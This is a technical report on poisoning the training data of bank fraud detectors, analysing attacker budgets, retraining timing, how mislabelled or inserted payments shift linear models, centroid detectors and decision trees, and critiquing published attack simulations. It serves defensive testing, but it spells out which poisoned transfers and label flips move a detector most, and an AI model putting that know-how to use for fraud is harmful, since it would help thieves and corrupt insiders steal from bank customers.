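The attacker's budget matters because a limit on poisoned rows is meaningless if extra rows are almost free. *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a huge web-image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make a similar point about industrial sensors, where a few suppliers make most of the equipment, so an attacker who finds one weakness can compromise many devices at negligible extra cost. Their example isn't financial, but a data vendor that serves a bank's whole customer base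 could create the same problem.

Unlike most attackers, an account thief makes money from each accepted transfer while also poisoning the data. The scarce resource is accounts. If access to an account costs €50 and the thief makes ten accepted transfers before the bank freezes it, 300 poisoned rows require 30 accounts and cost €1,500.

The attacker's budget is different from the number of rows the attack requires. Suciu and colleagues give their simulated attacker a minimum number of rows, below which the attack fails, and a maximum set by cost and the risk of suspicion. The threat model should set the maximum, and a simulation can then estimate the minimum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, that attacker can't succeed.

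### Adding time

A limit on the number of rows doesn't help much if the attacker can keep adding more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore limit the attack by time. Every example has a "birth date", the day it became available for collection. They define two quantities:

- *earliness* = t_end − t_first + 1
- *duration* = t_last − t_first + 1

Here t_first and t_last are the birth dates of the earliest and latest poisoned examples, and t_end is the day data collection ends. If collection ends on day 90 and the poisoned examples date from days 61 to 80, the earliness is 30 days and the duration is 20 days.

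A model is *temporally robust* for a given case if no attack within the stated earliness or duration can change its answer, however many examples the attacker adds or removes. Wang and Feizi tested a simple defence on news headlines, with models updated monthly. For a sizeable share of the test headlines, they proved that no attack could change the answer if it began no more than 8 to 11 months before collection ended, or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. They note that a defender can limit the number of examples as well as the time.

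The proof assumes that attackers can't directly set a record's birth date, meaning the time it was collected. This is reasonable for payments, because the bank itself records the time, but less so for vendor files that contain several years of history, unless the bank dates those rows by when it received them. An insider who can relabel old cases breaks the assumption altogether, because the changes affect data from before the attack began.

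A bank's label delay also determines when poison is useful. Suppose the bank retrains on day T, waits δ days before labelling an undisputed payment legitimate, and discards payments more than W days old. An accepted fraud on day t can then poison the new model, through the default label, only if

T − W ≤ t ≤ T − δ

Suppose the criminal group has eight weeks of access, and the bank retrains on days 14, 28, 42 and 56, using only transactions that are at least seven days old. The model trained on day 56 arrives as the group's access ends, so the last model the group can exploit is the one from day 42. Frauds after day 35 still make money but come too late to poison that model. The group therefore has at most 35 days of useful poisoning, rather than 56.

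Some detectors also give newer payments more weight. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, the black-box attacker approximates this weight as 1 − t/k, where t here means a payment's age in hours and k is a constant. If k is 1,000, a payment has a weight of 0.9 after 100 hours and 0.2 after 800. Poison added early can enter more versions of the model, but it has less weight in the later ones.

These limits disappear if the bank uses a *tabular foundation model*, which reads labelled rows whenever it makes a prediction instead of training on them first. In Alparslan's tests of two such models, a single mislabelled copy reversed 53% of the answers in one and 65% in the other. The poison can work as soon as it enters the table, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

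### Common errors

The most serious error is to let the attacker set aggregated features that the bank computes itself. Suppose a card has nine purchases in the past 30 days, totalling €360, for an average of €40. Adding the €180 purchase raises the count to ten, the total to €540 and the average to €54. A tester who changes only the average creates a record that no series of payments could produce. The simulated attacker should submit raw payments, and the bank's own code should compute the rest. A thief can influence aggregated features indirectly through payments, but needs to know the card's history to predict the result, and the terminal's history too if the detector uses it.

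Testers also let attackers practise without risk. Many attacks on image classifiers send the target thousands of trial inputs. Lunghi and colleagues point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that each trial a fraudster makes is a real payment that can get the card blocked. An attacker can avoid that risk by practising on a surrogate model, but needs data to build one. If the tester trains the surrogate on half of the bank's own records, the attack is no longer black-box.

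A threat model for payment fraud makes the attacker too weak if it requires altered inputs to look normal to a person, as research on images often does. Investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so a fraud that looks absurd to a person can succeed if it gets past the automatic checks.

### Three completed examples

The table below applies these choices, with illustrative quantities, to a bank with two million payments in its training data, 6,000 of them labelled as fraud. The thief belongs to the criminal group with thirty accounts and gets two transfers per account accepted each week for five weeks. The insider mislabels two frauds a day for 60 working days. The intruder has compromised the vendor that supplies risk scores for the devices customers pay from, and alters 1% of the 800,000 scores the bank uses.

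| | Account thief | Insider who labels cases | Compromised data vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Larger transfers from the thirty accounts pass | An accomplice's frauds pass | Frauds from chosen devices pass |
| Can write | New payments from those accounts | Labels only | Device scores, on new rows and any history it resends |
| Label influence | None; accepted frauds become "legitimate" by default | Direct, on the insider's own cases | None, unless the bank also takes labels from the vendor |
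| Leverage | Amount and time; recipient only among accounts the group controls | None | The device score only |
| Knows | F and P; part of U | P; part of F and D; U for cases the insider has opened | The vendor's own part of F |
| Doesn't know | A, w, D | A, w | A, w, D, U, P |
| Count | 300 rows | 120 labels | 8,000 rows |
| Share | 0.015% of payments | 0.006% of payments, but 2% of frauds | 0.4% of payments |
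| Cost | €1,500 for access to the accounts | A bribe and the risk of dismissal | One break-in; further rows are almost free |
| Time | Earliness and duration of 35 days | 12 weeks, or further back if the insider can reopen old cases | As long as the break-in goes unnoticed; resent history can carry older dates |

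## Working out how poisoned examples move the decision boundary

Whether the account thief's 300 rows can do harm depends on where they fall among the unpoisoned rows and how the training algorithm weights them. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier with a single feature.

### One feature and one threshold

Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments labelled legitimate, averaging €100, and some known frauds averaging €900. Its classifier uses only the amount and accepts any payment up to a threshold halfway between the two averages, which is €500.

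A criminal group makes 50 payments of exactly €500. The bank accepts them, no cardholder complains in time, and they enter the training data as legitimate. The legitimate average rises to

(1,000 × 100 + 50 × 500) / 1,050 ≈ €119

and the threshold to (119 + 900) / 2, or about €509.5. The group then makes 50 payments of €509.5, and the next retraining moves the threshold to about €518.4. The steps keep shrinking, because each batch joins a larger pile of data and the legitimate average gets closer to the threshold.

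Honest customers slow the drift much more. The last column below assumes that 500 new honest payments, also averaging €100, arrive before each retraining.

| Retraining | Threshold with no new honest payments | Threshold with 500 new honest payments each time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | €500 | €500 |
| 1 | €509.5 | €506.5 |
| 2 | €518.4 | €509.6 |
| 5 | €541.8 | €513.6 |
| 10 | €572.7 | €515.8 |

The new honest payments keep the threshold from rising past about €519. One new payment in eleven is poisoned, so the legitimate average settles at (10 × 100 + T) / 11, where T is the threshold. T is also halfway between that average and €900, and both conditions hold only at T ≈ €519. Without the honest payments, the threshold would keep rising towards €900, but the group would need 61 retrainings and about 3,050 accepted payments to reach €700.

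The threshold rises because the payments are mislabelled. If investigators had caught the first 50 payments, and the bank already had 200 frauds on file, the average fraud would have fallen to €820 and the threshold to €460. The group cannot raise the threshold faster with payments of €800, because the bank would refuse them, but an insider who changes labels is not limited to payments the bank would accept.

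### One customer's average

Fifty payments moved the bank-wide threshold by less than €10, but five can have a large effect on a figure computed for one customer. Take a customer with 20 payments averaging €100, and add five of €500. The average becomes

(20 × 100 + 5 × 500) / 25 = €180

If the detector blocks anything above five times a customer's average, the limit for this customer has risen from €500 to €900. Adding the same five payments to the pool of 1,000 would have raised the shared threshold by about €1.

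If the bank fits a separate model or limit to each customer, the five payments are training examples and have poisoned that model or limit. If the average is only an input to a shared model, the payments have changed the customer's history but not the model, so cleaning the training data wouldn't help.

### A detector built on a running average

Barreno and colleagues analysed a spherical detector with no legitimate data to limit how far an attacker could move it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) adds legitimate data to the analysis. Its detector keeps the average of all the points it has accepted and accepts any new point within a distance r of that average. The attacker knows the average exactly.

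The best poisoned point lies at the very edge of the accepted region, r away from the average in the direction the attacker wants. Suppose the detector starts with n honest points. When the k-th poisoned point arrives, it becomes one of n + k points, so it moves the average by r / (n + k). After i poisoned points, the total shift is

r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≤ r · ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to shift the average by D radii. With n = 1,000, a shift of one radius takes about 1,718 points. The number required grows exponentially with distance because each point added reduces the effect of later ones.

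Unfortunately, this protection depends on the bank never forgetting anything, and a bank that never forgets can't follow its customers' changing habits. Kloft and Laskov show that if the detector keeps only a fixed number n of points, the shift becomes simply r · i/n. The cost then rises in a straight line:

| Shift wanted | Points needed if the detector keeps all data (n = 1,000) | Points needed with a fixed window of 1,000 |
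|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The attacker's progress is exactly linear if each new point replaces a copy of the current average, and linear on average if it replaces a random point. Discarding the oldest point, as a sliding window does, is no safer. Another rule discards the stored point most similar to the new one, to preserve variety. In simulations of this rule, progress was still linear, and it was faster when the data had more features. An attack on real web traffic advanced at a similar steady rate.

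Giving recent data extra weight has the same effect as a short window. If every new point gets a weight of 1/1,000 and the weights of older points shrink in proportion, an attacker needs 1,000 points to shift the detector by one radius. Doubling the weight of new points halves that to 500. The bank's detector then adapts faster to changes in customer behaviour, but attackers can also shift it faster.

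The analysis so far assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. If honest points keep arriving and the attacker supplies only a share ν of the stream, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. At 5% the limit is about 0.05 of a radius, and to move the average by a whole radius the attacker must supply half of the data. The same effect kept the one-feature threshold below €519.

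The ceiling assumes that the detector goes on accepting all the honest points. Once it has drifted far enough to reject some, they stop pulling it back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a stop rule: if the false-alarm rate goes above α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. The ceiling then becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

which for ν = 5% and α = 1% is about 0.06 of a radius.

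Under these formulas, the account thief can move a single customer's average much further than a bank-wide one. Three hundred rows among two million are only 0.015% of the data, which could hardly move a bank-wide average. But if a victim makes 15 payments and the thief makes ten, the thief supplies 40% of that customer's data and can move the average by at most two-thirds of a radius. Few banks rely on a detector this simple, though many compute customer averages that behave like it.

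### The attacker's problem in general

For other classifiers there is usually no neat formula, so researchers state poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) give a version for logistic regression in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*:

- choose the poisoned rows P to maximise L(D, β̂),
- where β̂ is the value of β that minimises L(D ∪ P, β) + λ‖β‖².

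D is the clean training data, β is the model's weights, and L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. The first line is the attacker's choice, made knowing that the bank will then train on the result. The second line is the bank's ordinary training, with a penalty λ that discourages large weights.

The attacker's powers determine what P may contain. In label flipping, the attacker chooses which existing labels to change, and this choice replaces P. When inserting points, the attacker chooses the features of new rows and perhaps their labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker chooses only the features. A thief without inside help is also limited to poisoned payments that the current detector accepts. The thief's goal is narrower than general damage, so the top line should measure the loss on the thief's own planned transfers, with "fraud" as the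 correct label.

It is hard to find the most damaging poisoned examples because the attacker would have to retrain the model to test each candidate set, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick just ten labels out of 1,000. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) described an early shortcut in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. The researchers copied a random training point, gave it the wrong label, and calculated how the boundary would respond if the point moved slightly. They then moved the point in the direction that raised the error most, and repeated the process until the error stopped rising.

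In the reported runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, adding one mislabelled point with carefully chosen features raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The wrong label alone did much less damage, so most of the harm came from the choice of features. However, the attacker knew all the training data, and one example has far more influence among 100 than it would among a bank's millions.

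When a model is retrained, an attack's success depends on when it is measured. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes attacks on a stream of data whose effect counts only at the end, which suit a group preparing one large transfer, from those whose effect counts throughout, which suit a thief who steals every week. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), the attacker uses early batches to make the model more sensitive to a later one, which then causes the visible damage, so a bank that examined only the last batch before a failure would miss part of the cause.

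### What poisoned rows do to a linear model

A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression then turns the total into a probability m, here the probability of fraud. Let x be a row's features, and let y be 1 if its label is "fraud" and 0 if it is "legitimate". Each row contributes

(m − y) · x

to a sum that training must bring to zero, once the penalty on large weights is included. A poisoned row upsets the balance, and the weights change until it is restored.

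Under the formula, an accepted fraud labelled "legitimate" contributes 0.2x if its score was 0.2, but only 0.01x if it looked almost perfectly ordinary and scored 0.01. The payments most certain to get past the detector are therefore the least effective as poison, and a thief who wants to move the boundary has to submit payments close to it.

Flipping a label has more effect than getting a new fraud accepted. Relabelling an existing fraud as legitimate changes its contribution from (m − 1)x to mx, a difference of x whatever the score. If the bank automatically approves only payments scoring 0.3 or less, a newly accepted fraud contributes at most 0.3x. One flip by the insider therefore initially has more effect than three accepted frauds with the same features. This comparison holds for small changes and assumes that the bank uses the model's probability directly as its score.

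The training algorithm uses the recorded label whether or not it is true. A genuine purchase that looks suspicious therefore has the same effect on the weights as a fraud with the same features and the same "legitimate" label. A clean-label attacker exploits this by choosing features that will move the weights in the direction they want under whatever label the bank assigns.

Poisoned examples may make a neural network misclassify a target while barely moving the decision boundary. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) compares two ways of training an image classifier on poisoned pictures. When only the last layer could change, the poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. When the whole network could change, 50 poisoned pictures barely rotated it, but the attack could still succeed. The earlier layers can learn to represent the target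 picture differently, which puts it on the wrong side of the boundary.

Costa and colleagues measured how much harm inserted rows can do to logistic regression on eight public datasets. They fixed the labels in advance, half in each class, and let the attacker choose features anywhere in the permitted range. With 5 poisoned rows for every 100 clean ones, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on breast-cancer records, 13 points on a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, and 26 points on spam email. With 20 per 100, the loss on banknotes reached 29 points, while the loss on spam barely grew. The computation usually took less than a second.

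Those figures could understate or overstate the worst case. The method used to produce them finds good attacks but can't guarantee the best one, and none of the 128 longer runs proved that it had found the best, so a stronger attack may exist. The figures could also be too high, because some of the poisoned rows may combine values that no real banknote or email could have. Such impossible combinations are likely to be a serious problem for a bank that computes its own aggregated features.

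### What they do to decision trees

Most of the banks' models consist of decision trees, which respond to poison differently. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is above €200, with an answer at the end of each path. To build one, the training algorithm tries many questions at each step and keeps the one that best separates the classes. It often measures this separation by *information gain*, which is how much a question reduces the mixing of the two labels.

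Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) point out in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* that a question's gain depends only on how many rows of each class fall on each side. In one small example, four positive rows and one negative row fall on the left of a question whose gain is 0.16. Relabelling one of the four positives cuts the gain to 0.05, and relabelling the negative raises it to 0.44. If another question had a gain of 0.10, relabelling the positive would make the algorithm use that question instead.

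The top of the tree divides thousands of rows, so flipping a single label rarely changes anything there. Lower down, where a question may divide only a few dozen rows, one flip can replace the question and everything below it. The method of Calzavara and colleagues saves time by rebuilding only the part of the tree that a flip would disturb. It measures the damage, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats the process. On the Musk2 dataset, flipping at most 10% of labels this way reduced the F1 score (which combines the share of positives found with the share of alarms that are correct) from 0.88 to between 0.34 and 0.39. The best method that ignored the workings of the tree reduced it to 0.49.

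In a decision tree, an inserted row affects only the path it follows. Suppose a path ends with ten frauds and four legitimate payments, so the tree classifies payments there as fraud. Adding seven accepted frauds with similar features, labelled legitimate, would bring the count to eleven legitimate and ten fraudulent, and the tree would classify every later payment on that path as legitimate. Extreme values don't help the attacker, because only the side of a cut on which a value falls matters. A €1 million payment counts for no more than a €1,000 payment that follows the same path, whereas in a linear model it could dominate the sum.

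This helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of labels at random in two datasets of small images. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine lost up to about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest always lost less than 1. Yet in Alparslan's tests, a single mislabelled copy reversed almost every chosen prediction in a random forest and hardly any in logistic regression. Random errors are scattered over many paths, so the trees outvote them, but an aimed error falls on the paths that decide the chosen prediction. A forest that tolerates random label errors may therefore still be easy to poison so that it misclassifies one customer.

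Targeted, clean-label attacks on tree ensembles should worry a bank most, but they have the least theory behind them. Trees have no gradient to follow, so the usual shortcuts for solving the two-level problem don't work. Calzavara and colleagues studied how label flips degrade a model's general performance, and left clean-label and targeted attacks on ensembles for future work. An account thief needs an attack that is both clean-label and targeted, so for now a bank has to use simulation to find out how such an attack would move the decision boundary.

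### Why the errors can appear late

The setup in *Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models* helps explain why the error in that experiment was only 0.73% after ten rounds but 30% after fifteen. Zhan, Zhang and Zhou (2024) trained a small neural network on 100 artificial points. In each round they updated it on five new poisoned points alone, placed to push the boundary in one direction.

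The late jump probably occurred because the boundary first crossed the gap between the two classes, where there were almost no examples to misclassify, and only then reached a dense group of them. The one-feature example behaves in the same way. If the fraud amounts follow a bell curve around €900 with a standard deviation of €100, a threshold of €600 misses 0.13% of them, one of €700 misses 2.3%, one of €800 misses 16% and one of €850 misses 31%. The first €100 of drift from €500 barely changes the error rate, so a chart of it would look flat even though the threshold had already moved well towards the frauds.

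Zeng and colleagues take the reported percentages as misclassification rates and suggest that the same drift could affect credit and fraud models that banks keep retraining. The evidence for that is thin. The paper labels its column only "Attack result", and the 0.21% it gives for round five can't be a share of 100 test points, because any such share would be a whole percentage. By round fifteen the attacker had added 75 points to the original 100, and no new honest data had been added. A bank that retrains on its full recent history has a great deal of honest data to counteract the poisoned points. The shape of the curve is a fair warning, but a bank can't infer anything about its own model from the number of rounds.

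### What makes a dataset resistant

Some datasets are hard to poison even without a defence. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask why in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They ran the best available attacks on linear models, adding 3 poisoned rows for every 100 clean ones. The table gives their results for a linear support vector machine on four of the datasets.

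| Dataset | Error before | Rise in error, in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

*Separation* is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured along the direction the model uses to classify. *Spread* is how far the cases in each class vary around their average in that direction. The *permitted range* is the greatest distance allowed between two poisoned points in that direction. Poisoning did the least damage on datasets with high values in the last two columns.

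High accuracy before an attack does not show that a classifier is safe from poisoning. The model for the Adult data misclassified about one case in five before the attack, and poisoning increased its error only slightly. When the researchers removed the Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the initial error fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised it by 33 percentage points.

For the simplest case, they prove what the best attack is. Each class follows a bell curve on a single feature, with equal numbers and equal spread, and the attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u. The attacker does best by putting every point at one of the two ends with the label that is wrong for that end. If u is large enough, this can reverse the classifier altogether, so that it calls most frauds legitimate and most legitimate payments fraud. Otherwise it moves the boundary by some distance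 s, and the error becomes

½Φ((−d + 2s) / 2σ) + ½Φ((−d − 2s) / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the class averages, σ is the standard deviation of each class, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

With the averages at €100 and €900, d is €800. If σ is €100, moving the boundary by €100 raises the error from 0.003% to 0.07%. If σ is €200, the same move raises it from 2.3% to 3.7%. The shift adds more than twenty times as much error in the second case because the classes overlap more.

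Clean data also helps if it resembles the poisoned data and arrives at least as fast as the bank discards old payments. A decision tree, for example, may separate grocery purchases from large transfers at its first split, and after that clean grocery records do nothing to offset poisoned transfers.

Limits on feature values weaken each poisoned row, at least in linear models. If every feature is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no row can contribute more than one unit per feature to the sum in logistic regression. A card's spending limit similarly caps the transaction amount, and the existing detector narrows the range further by blocking transactions it already flags. Defences that deliberately limit each example's influence extend the same idea.

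Suya and colleagues describe their finding as a correlation, although gradually changing one factor in the digit data did gradually change the damage. Costa and colleagues say that their eight datasets establish no general rule, and that scaling and the penalty on large weights also affect the outcome. Still, when the attacker added only a few rows (3 per 100 clean ones in one paper and 5 per 100 in the other), classifiers trained on spam email data were damaged the most in both papers. Fraudsters, like spammers, try to make their activity look legitimate. A bank should therefore expect fraudulent and legitimate payments to be poorly separated in its own data, and measure that separation for the payments an attacker would want to get through.

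## Simulating an attack on a bank's fraud detector

Paladini and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment for a bank to imitate if it wants to simulate poisoning on a copy of its own model. They attacked six fraud detectors using an Italian bank's records, and they describe the attack closely enough for a bank to rebuild it on a test system. However, they left out a comparison that would show how much of the theft the poisoning caused.

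### The data and the detectors

The detectors learned from 475,767 bank transfers that 58,508 customers made between October 2014 and February 2015. Almost all the transfers were real and legitimate. The bank supplied only 627 real frauds, so the researchers generated about 4,200 more to bring the share of fraud to roughly 1%. In some of these, a criminal logs in from another device with stolen credentials, while in others malware on the victim's device redirects a transfer the victim was making. The simulated poisoner uses only the first method.

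Each record holds the amount and time, the recipient's account and its country, and details of the internet connection. The researchers computed 174 features from these records and chose 30 to 34 of them for each detector. Many of the chosen features describe the customer's dealings with the recipient, such as the total sent to the same account in 30 days.

Four of the detectors were a random forest, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. The fifth was XGBoost, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. The sixth, called "active learning", combined the random forest with a second neural network that looks for unusual records.

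The researchers tuned all six detectors to give one missed fraud roughly the same weight as a hundred false alarms. On ordinary test data, the detectors caught 90% to 94% of frauds but also flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers. The two-month test period contained about 170,000 transfers, so the random forest, with a false-positive rate of 7.3%, would have raised about 12,000 false alarms, or 200 a day. A bank with too few analysts to review that many would raise its threshold for flagging transfers, and more of the attacker's transfers would get through than in the experiment.

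The detectors retrained every week or every two weeks. Each transfer's weight decayed as e^(−t/4380), where t is its age in hours. After two months, a transfer still counted 72% as much as a new one, so poison from the first week kept most of its influence until the end.

### The attack, round by round

The attacker starts with thirty randomly chosen customers whose accounts they already control, and repeats the same steps for two months:

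1. Read the victim's past transfers.
2. Draft new transfers whose amounts and times fit the victim's habits.
3. Score each draft with a surrogate model, which the researchers call an Oracle. If the score is too high, lower the amount and try again, and drop the draft once it would earn too little.
4. Submit the remaining transfers. If the detector flags any of them, the bank freezes the account and the attack on that customer ends.
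5. Wait for the bank to retrain, then begin again with more transfers and larger amounts.

The first round involves only evasion, because the model hasn't yet been trained on any of the attacker's transfers. The researchers call the later rounds the poisoning phase.

An attacker with full (white-box) knowledge uses an exact copy of the bank's detector as the surrogate. Gray-box and black-box attackers have to build their own. In the experiment, they trained an XGBoost model on 588,211 transfers from 2012 and 2013. This surrogate accepted only 9% to 18% of the drafts.

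### How much the attacker stole

The attackers with limited knowledge stole between €41,995 and €388,342. The detectors stopped at least one fraud against 53% to 91% of the thirty victims, but often only after earlier transfers had gone through. The table shows some of the results for detectors that retrained every two weeks. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Detector | Greedy, black-box: stolen | Detection time | Conservative, black-box: stolen | Detection time | Greedy, white-box: stolen |
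|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | 10.3 days | €41,995 | 16.2 days | €347,093 |
| Active learning | €62,549 | 10.0 days | €46,622 | 12.5 days | €279,612 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 9.7 days | €146,790 | 14.3 days | €468,046 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 4.0 days | €230,800 | 4.2 days | €871,092 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 5.4 days | €217,882 | 6.9 days | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 4.5 days | €187,034 | 2.7 days | €1,029,231 |

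The greedy black-box attacker stole more than five times as much when the bank used the support vector machine as when it used the random forest, although the two detectors had caught similar shares of ordinary fraud. A bank therefore can't judge its exposure to this attack from its detector's usual performance figures.

No detector caught the white-box attacker, because this attacker submits only transfers that an exact copy of the detector has already accepted. The amount stolen is therefore more informative than the detection rate. Even with full knowledge, the greedy attacker took only a third as much from the random forest as from the support vector machine, because the random forest accepted about 2% of the draft transfers and the support vector machine accepted 22%.

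Partial knowledge made little consistent difference to how much the attacker stole. With the greedy strategy, the gray-box attacker stole more than the black-box attacker from the random forest (€105,473 against €65,107) but less from XGBoost (€190,480 against €264,530). Extra knowledge is unlikely to have hurt the attacker, so the XGBoost result is probably due to chance. With three runs and thirty random victims, the results depend heavily on which victims are chosen, and Paladini and colleagues attribute similar swings elsewhere in their results to that choice. They don't report the spread between runs, so a difference of a few tens of thousands of euros may mean nothing.

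The paper gives its poisoning rates in ten-thousandths of a percent, so a printed value of 135.20% means 0.01352%, or about 64 of the 475,767 transfers. The converted rates mean that attackers with limited knowledge got 55 to 114 frauds accepted, and those with full knowledge got 99 to 203. The largest theft, of just over €1 million, took about 167 transfers averaging €6,150.

### Greed and patience

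Against the random forest, the greedy black-box attacker got about 55 transfers accepted, worth €1,190 each on average. The conservative attacker got about 88 accepted, worth about €480 each on average. The conservative strategy put 60% more mislabelled rows into the training data and delayed detection by six days, but earned a third less.

The conservative strategy did not even delay detection reliably. The support vector machine caught the conservative attacker after 2.7 days and the greedy one after 4.5. The result for the random forest reversed when the attacker had gray-box knowledge, with a median detection time of 13.8 days for the greedy strategy and 10.3 for the conservative one. Across the twelve comparisons with limited knowledge, the detectors caught the conservative attacker later in eight and sooner in four.

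The results for money stolen were much more consistent. The greedy attacker stole more than the conservative one in every combination of detector and attacker knowledge except one of the 18, the white-box attack on the neural network. The medium strategy sometimes stole more than either, including the largest amount taken with limited knowledge, €388,342 from the logistic regression. A bank that tests its detector only against a conservative attacker would probably underestimate its losses over two months.

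### What retraining contributed

The amounts stolen grew during the attack, with an average weekly increase of 21% to 128% for attackers with limited knowledge. Paladini and colleagues attribute this growth to poisoning, but every detector they attacked later trained on the frauds it had accepted. They report no run with a frozen model, or with a model that retrained on everything except the frauds, so their results don't show how much of the growth was due to poisoning.

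The attacker's own plan is one of those causes. In each new round, the greedy attacker increases the number of transfers by 25% and their value by at least 40%. If the surrogate and the detector let everything through, the total value transferred rises by at least 75%, because 1.25 × 1.40 = 1.75. The corresponding figures for the conservative attacker are 40% and 20%, which give a rise of 68%. The total would grow just as much against a lenient detector that never retrained.

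The victims' altered histories are another cause, because each accepted transfer makes a larger one look less unusual even before the bank retrains.

Comparing the two retraining schedules partly tests whether the attacker gained mainly from the detector being trained on accepted frauds. If so, a bank that retrained twice as often should usually have lost a noticeably different amount. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall. The clearest exception was again the neural network under a white-box attack, where the bank lost between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining and between €461,355 and €555,422 with retraining every two weeks. But the attacker starts a new round after each retraining, so the weekly schedule also allowed twice as many planned increases.

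The same problem affects a later master's thesis from the same university, Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. Ventura attacked eight detectors trained on what appears to be the same bank's data. When the detector retrained weekly instead of every two weeks, the white-box attacker stole 3.8 to 5.7 times as much from customers who sent money within Italy. Ventura attributes the increase to faster poisoning.

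Another explanation is that weekly rounds give the thief more chances to increase the theft. Suppose a thief steals 40% more each round and the detector never changes. The total is 34.4 times the first round's theft after eight weekly rounds, and 7.1 times after four fortnightly rounds. The weekly thief therefore takes 4.8 times as much without poisoning anything. Planned increases of 30% and 50% give ratios of 3.9 and 6.1, close to the ends of the range that Ventura observed.

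Ventura's black-box results also suggest that the attacker's plan explains much of the growth. The black-box attacker doesn't know the bank's retraining schedule and always updates the surrogate weekly. For each of the eight detectors, the amount stolen from the same group of customers differed by less than 20% between the two bank schedules. With the random forest, for example, the attacker stole €1.66 million under weekly retraining and €1.53 million under two-weekly retraining. Poisoning may still have had an effect, because the detectors on both schedules trained on accepted frauds.

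### Evasion without retraining

The nearest thing to a frozen baseline is an evasion study from 2020. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, trained their detectors on transfers from October to January and attacked them in February, with no retraining in between. They drew on the same two periods of Italian bank data and also used a surrogate to select the transfers. Their attacker followed one of three fixed plans:

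- 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 customers;
- 10 transfers of €10,000 from each of 160 customers;
- 5 transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers.

The table compares the share of submitted frauds that each detector accepted from a black-box attacker in the two studies.

| Detector | 2020 study, no retraining | Paladini and colleagues, with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60–63% | 49–62% |
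| Neural network | 85–89% | 75–83% |
| Logistic regression | 98–100% | 73–79% |

The frozen detectors missed at least as large a share of the frauds as the detectors trained on poisoned data. The comparison isn't a fair test of poisoning, because the 2020 detectors flagged only the most suspicious 1% of transfers and the later ones flagged far more. But it does show that even an evasion rate above 80% is no evidence that an attacker has poisoned the model.

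BankSealer, one of the systems in the 2020 study, was in use at the partner bank at the time, and the researchers kept the settings the bank's analysts had chosen. It accepted 75% to 95% of the black-box attacker's frauds and detected the attack on only 6% to 26% of the victims. According to Carminati and colleagues, the analysts had set it mainly to treat transactions from abroad as suspicious, but the simulated attacker connected from an Italian address. A bank with a similar weakness would lose money long before poisoning became its main concern.

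### Adding the missing comparison

A bank can separate the causes by running the same attack four times. In every run, the detector retrains on the same days and with the same honest transfers. A model that is never retrained would be a poorer control, because it would become less accurate as customers' habits changed, and the bank might mistake that for an effect of the attack. The amounts in the table are invented.

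| Run | Attacker's amounts | Accepted frauds enter the customer's history | Accepted frauds enter the training data | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay level | No | No | €60,000 |
| B | Rise each round | No | No | €85,000 |
| C | Rise each round | Yes | No | €105,000 |
| D | Rise each round | Yes | Yes, as "legitimate" | €130,000 |

Here the planned increases add €25,000 (B minus A), the altered histories add €20,000 (C minus B) and poisoning adds €25,000 (D minus C). A tester who ran only D and saw the weekly thefts climb might have attributed most of the €130,000 to poisoning. The attack would still meet the criminal group's objective, since the group steals more than €50,000 in total and 24% more than it would from a model that never trains on the accepted frauds.

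All four runs should use the same victims, starting dates and surrogate, so that luck affects them equally. The bank should then repeat all four with other victims and report the spread of the results as well as the average. Carminati and colleagues ran each of their experiments ten times, which is a more sensible minimum than three.

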